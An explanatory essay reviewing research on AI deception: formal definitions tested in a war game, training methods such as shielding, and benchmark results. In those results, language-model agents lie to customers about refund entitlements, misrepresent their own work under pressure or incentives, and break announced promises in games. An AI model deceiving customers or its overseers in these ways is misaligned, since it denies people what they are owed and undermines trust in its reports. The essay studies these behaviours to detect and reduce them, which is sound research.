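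Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with 90 percent probability and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends its position or retreats, and then an enemy decides whether to attack. The army gains 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack. It also gains 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The enemy gains 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

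In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because the enemy would attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. So it defends to influence the enemy, which satisfies the condition about intention.

The enemy leaves the army alone, as it would if it knew the army was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. It therefore believes the army is strong, which is false when the army is weak. The army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. All three conditions hold, so the weak army deceives the enemy.

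The definition gives the intuitive answer here, but it uses "believe" in an unusual way. A weak army that always defends doesn't count as believing it is weak, although it has observed its own strength. The enemy counts as having a false belief even though it knows that one army in ten is weak and is playing as well as it can. Economists who say that deception requires beliefs that are wrong on average would not accept that the army has deceived the enemy. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a definition with degrees of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

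Requiring intention excludes a submarine that honestly reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel, and requiring that the signaller not believe the statement excludes a tennis umpire who makes a wrong call in good faith. Ward and colleagues had used a broader definition in 2022, without beliefs or intentions. Under that earlier definition, an AI system could have an incentive to deceive someone by denying her information that the system itself didn't have.

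The 2023 definition is awkward to apply to the robots with blue lights. A robot's network stays the same throughout its life, so it would keep lighting up far from the food even if the others stopped responding. Only its descendants could change, through mutation and selection. Any intention in Ward and colleagues' sense would therefore belong to the evolving population rather than to a single robot.

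### Training deception away

A definition of deception that a program can check can also be used in training. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares two ways of doing this in the war game and a betting game.

A method called *path-specific objectives* removes the signaller's ability to influence the target during training. In the war game, the army then learns from the direct rewards for defending and retreating, so it retreats when it is weak. With the payoffs above, this honesty lowers the army's average outcome from 2.9 to 2.8 and raises the enemy's from 0.9 to 1.

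The betting game shows the weakness of this method. An adviser sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a report to a bettor who is trying to guess it. The adviser normally gains when the bettor is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the bettor chose the next number up, with 0 following 2. Without a safeguard, the adviser learns to lie in those cases, and the bettor still does best to follow its reports because nine in ten are true. But if the adviser can't influence the bettor during training, its reports don't affect its reward, so it learns nothing.

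The other method, *shielding*, starts with a policy known to be honest. When training finds a policy with a higher reward, the program tests it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. In the betting game, the adviser learned to report the true number every time.

This works as a demonstration, but the betting game has only six possible situations, and a program couldn't test every conversation a language model might have. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from and a particular statement to check, so an agent could pass the test while deceiving the target about something else. In both games the target's policy stayed fixed, so the target couldn't adapt to the signaller.

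### Language models in games of conflict

Language models are a harder test for the theory, because they learn from human writing as well as from rewards. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 of them without telling any to deceive. Most of the models dated from 2023 to 2025, so the results are not a guide to current models.

The instructions set out the order of play: the model chose A or B and then wrote a message to another player, who chose last. The researchers counted a misrepresentation when the message announced one choice and the model had made the other. They ran each condition 144 times per model, with these payoffs:

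- In *Matching Pennies*, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the model gets 20 points and its opponent gets none if both choose A.
- In *Stag Hunt*, both players do best if both choose A. Choosing B guarantees 10 points, while choosing A alone earns nothing.
- In *Nihilism*, every outcome is worth 0 to both players.

Wagner and Arkin's formulas give Matching Pennies an interdependence of 1 and a correspondence of −1, the strongest case for deception. In Stag Hunt, the players share interests, and the game meets Wagner and Arkin's threshold for conflict only if the reward for cooperating is barely above 10. In Nihilism, neither player has anything to gain. Deception should therefore be common only in Matching Pennies.

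| Condition compared with ordinary Matching Pennies | Models that misrepresented their choice significantly less often |
|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 of 18 |
| Nihilism | 11 of 18 |
| Matching Pennies, but the other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

Most of the models responded to whether anything was at stake, but few responded to whether interests were opposed or shared, which only partly supports the conflict test. In Stag Hunt, models announced A and chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves by encouraging cooperation while taking the safe option. But a model that has chosen B gets 10 points whatever its partner does, so the false message can't raise its score, and a partner who believes the message gets nothing.

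The highest rate of misrepresentation in Matching Pennies was roughly 50 percent. Ideal players facing each other would also misrepresent their choices half the time, but so would a model that picked its message by tossing a coin. The rate alone therefore can't show whether the messages were strategic or random. The lower rates in Nihilism are better evidence of strategy, because a coin-tossing model would still misrepresent its choice half the time there.

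Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests generally responded more when the game changed. The correlations were about 0.55 for the significant comparisons with Nihilism and Stag Hunt. Taylor and Bergen note that this doesn't show that better reasoning causes deception, because reasoning models also tend to receive more training.

### When a company gains from the lie

An agent in a game could also make a false statement because it misread the rules. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem with KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents. For example, a customer may be entitled to a refund to her card when the company would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the model is given the policy and her record and asked whether she is entitled to the refund. The results include only conversations in which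 it answered correctly.

The model then receives private instructions that favour the company's preferred outcome but never mention lying. Eighteen models went through 64 such cases at each of three levels of initial customer trust. A language model played the customer, and another judged whether the agent had made a false claim.

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 told no lies, and Claude Opus 4.8 told one. DeepSeek V4-Pro lied in 52 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the customer's initial trust, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 36 to 39 percent. On average, the 18 models lied in about 25 percent of cases. When they were instructed to deny the entitlement and invent a reason, they lied in about 69 percent on average, but GPT-5.5 still told no lies.

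All 18 models faced the same conflict between customer and company, so a test that looks only at the payoffs can't explain why one lied in half the cases and another never did. It also isn't obvious whose payoffs to use, because the money goes to the company, which is neither the model that lies nor the customer it lies to. A model that gives more weight to the company's instructions than to the customer's rights will lie more, but we would have to observe its behavior to learn how it weighs them.

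The customer's trust had little effect on how often models lied, but it had a large effect on how often the lies were detected. When the 11 models that lied most did so without instructions to deceive, customers who began with high trust detected 32 percent of the lies, compared with 72 percent for customers who began with low trust. The designers had programmed trusting customers to check fewer claims. A deceiver that followed Sarkadi and colleagues' model would have lied more often to the trusting customers, but the tested models weren't told how much the customer trusted them.

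### Pressure, rewards and the chance to cheat

Agents may also misrepresent their own work. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair shared the same facts and tools, but one added an inducement to deceive. They drew on theories of fraud for four kinds of inducement:

- *Pressure:* an editor warns that a missed deadline could mean replacement.
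- *Incentive:* the agent can gain a reward or a better ranking.
- *Opportunity:* a system checks that the attachments are there but takes the agent's word that it has reviewed them.
- *Conflict:* a department wants an assessment of new evidence but also wants to keep its original conclusion.

"Conflict" here means competing goals within a task, not a conflict of interest between deceiver and mark. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which some of the models deceived, first without an inducement and then with one.

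| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |

Inducements raised the rate of deception for every model and every type of task, by about 42 percentage points on average. In the tasks with tools, incentives produced the highest rate for eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest for seven. These results support the general idea that agents deceive more when they have a motive. But Claude Opus 5 deceived in more than half of the long tasks without any added inducement, which a test based on motive wouldn't predict unless finishing the task was itself the motive.

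These rates are much higher than the best results in KnownLieBench, partly because the two tests count different things. A model that never invents a refund policy may still claim to have finished a job when a tool has failed. With inducements, rates were lower on average for the coding tasks than for the other two types, perhaps because anyone can run the code to check it.

Adding inducements didn't always increase deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Its rate of deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent, while its refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. They suggest that the combined inducements made the invitation to deceive more obvious. A model of deception that adds up motives would have predicted more deception. However, they tried this only with Claude Opus 5 and added the inducements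 in only one order.

### Broken promises and kinder lies

Some agents deceive even when it doesn't help them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other deceived in more than 84 percent of cases when their instructions didn't mention deception. They made more false claims when explicitly permitted to deceive, but their win rates didn't improve.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. The two differed 65 percent of the time when the agents had permission to lie and 44 percent of the time without it. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and attacked another. Some of these mismatches may not be lies, because an agent could have changed its plan between turns.

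There is less evidence about white lies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) comes closest, with games in which agents announce what they will do, such as how many fish they will catch, and can then do otherwise. It sorts broken promises into win-win, selfish, altruistic and sabotaging ones. It also measures how often a model breaks a promise in each way when the game allows it, so a model doesn't look unselfish merely because it never had a chance to gain. But breaking a promise about fish is very different from lying to comfort an injured woman. In a closer test, a model would talk to a frightened patient, have reason to think the truth would harm her, and have nothing to gain for itself or its owner by lying.

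### Intention, imitation or role-play

Some of these results look like intention in Ward and colleagues' sense. Their test is whether an agent would act differently if its message weren't needed to produce the effect. Taylor and Bergen came close to this test by having the other player choose before the model sent its message, so the message could no longer influence the choice. Eleven models then misrepresented their own choices less often. Ward and colleagues' test differs in that it would also fix the other player's choice at the one the model wanted.

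Taylor and Bergen don't conclude that the models had intentions. They compare the behaviour to birds feigning injury, which can mislead a predator without intending to. A model could also have learned from its training text how people behave in competitive games, and produced the kind of message a player would send. They think strict memorisation is unlikely, since games with free-form messages are rare in the literature, but a model could still recognise the type of game and adopt the persona of a deceptive player.

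Role-play is an especially plausible explanation for the customer-service results. In the instructions, the model works for a company that stands to save money, and there are many stories about companies like that. A test could keep the payoffs the same and change the role, for example by describing the agent as a consumer advocate who earns the same bonus. If the lies disappeared, the role would be a better explanation than the payoffs. Taylor and Bergen suggest using games with counterintuitive rules, in which copying familiar behaviour would lead the model to the wrong move.

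Deception can also come from both imitation and strategy. Chen and colleagues, in *AI Deception*, list imitation of training data as one source of deceptive tendencies, alongside rewards that fail to capture what designers want and goals that generalise badly to new situations. A model could learn a way of lying from human text, then learn through further training to use it more where it is rewarded.

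Looking inside models hasn't settled the matter. KnownLieBench examined two models in 16 short scenarios, using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words it might be about to produce. In one, Qwen3.5-27B, a signal for "yes, the customer is entitled" was present when the customer asked her question and dropped sharply as the model began to answer under instructions to deny the claim. This suggests that the correct answer was still available just before the false one. But the same would be true of an actor who knows the truth and reads out a false line, and KnownLieBench warns against treating the signal as a measure of belief or intent.

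The customer loses her refund under any of these explanations, but they suggest different remedies. If a model lies because of its role, a company could reduce the lies by rewriting the instructions. If training has rewarded lies that work, the model may go on telling them in other roles. In the KnownLieBench experiments, fine-tuning a few models on responses chosen for their honesty significantly reduced lying under incentive. The fine-tuning could have changed either the character the models play or the goals they pursue.
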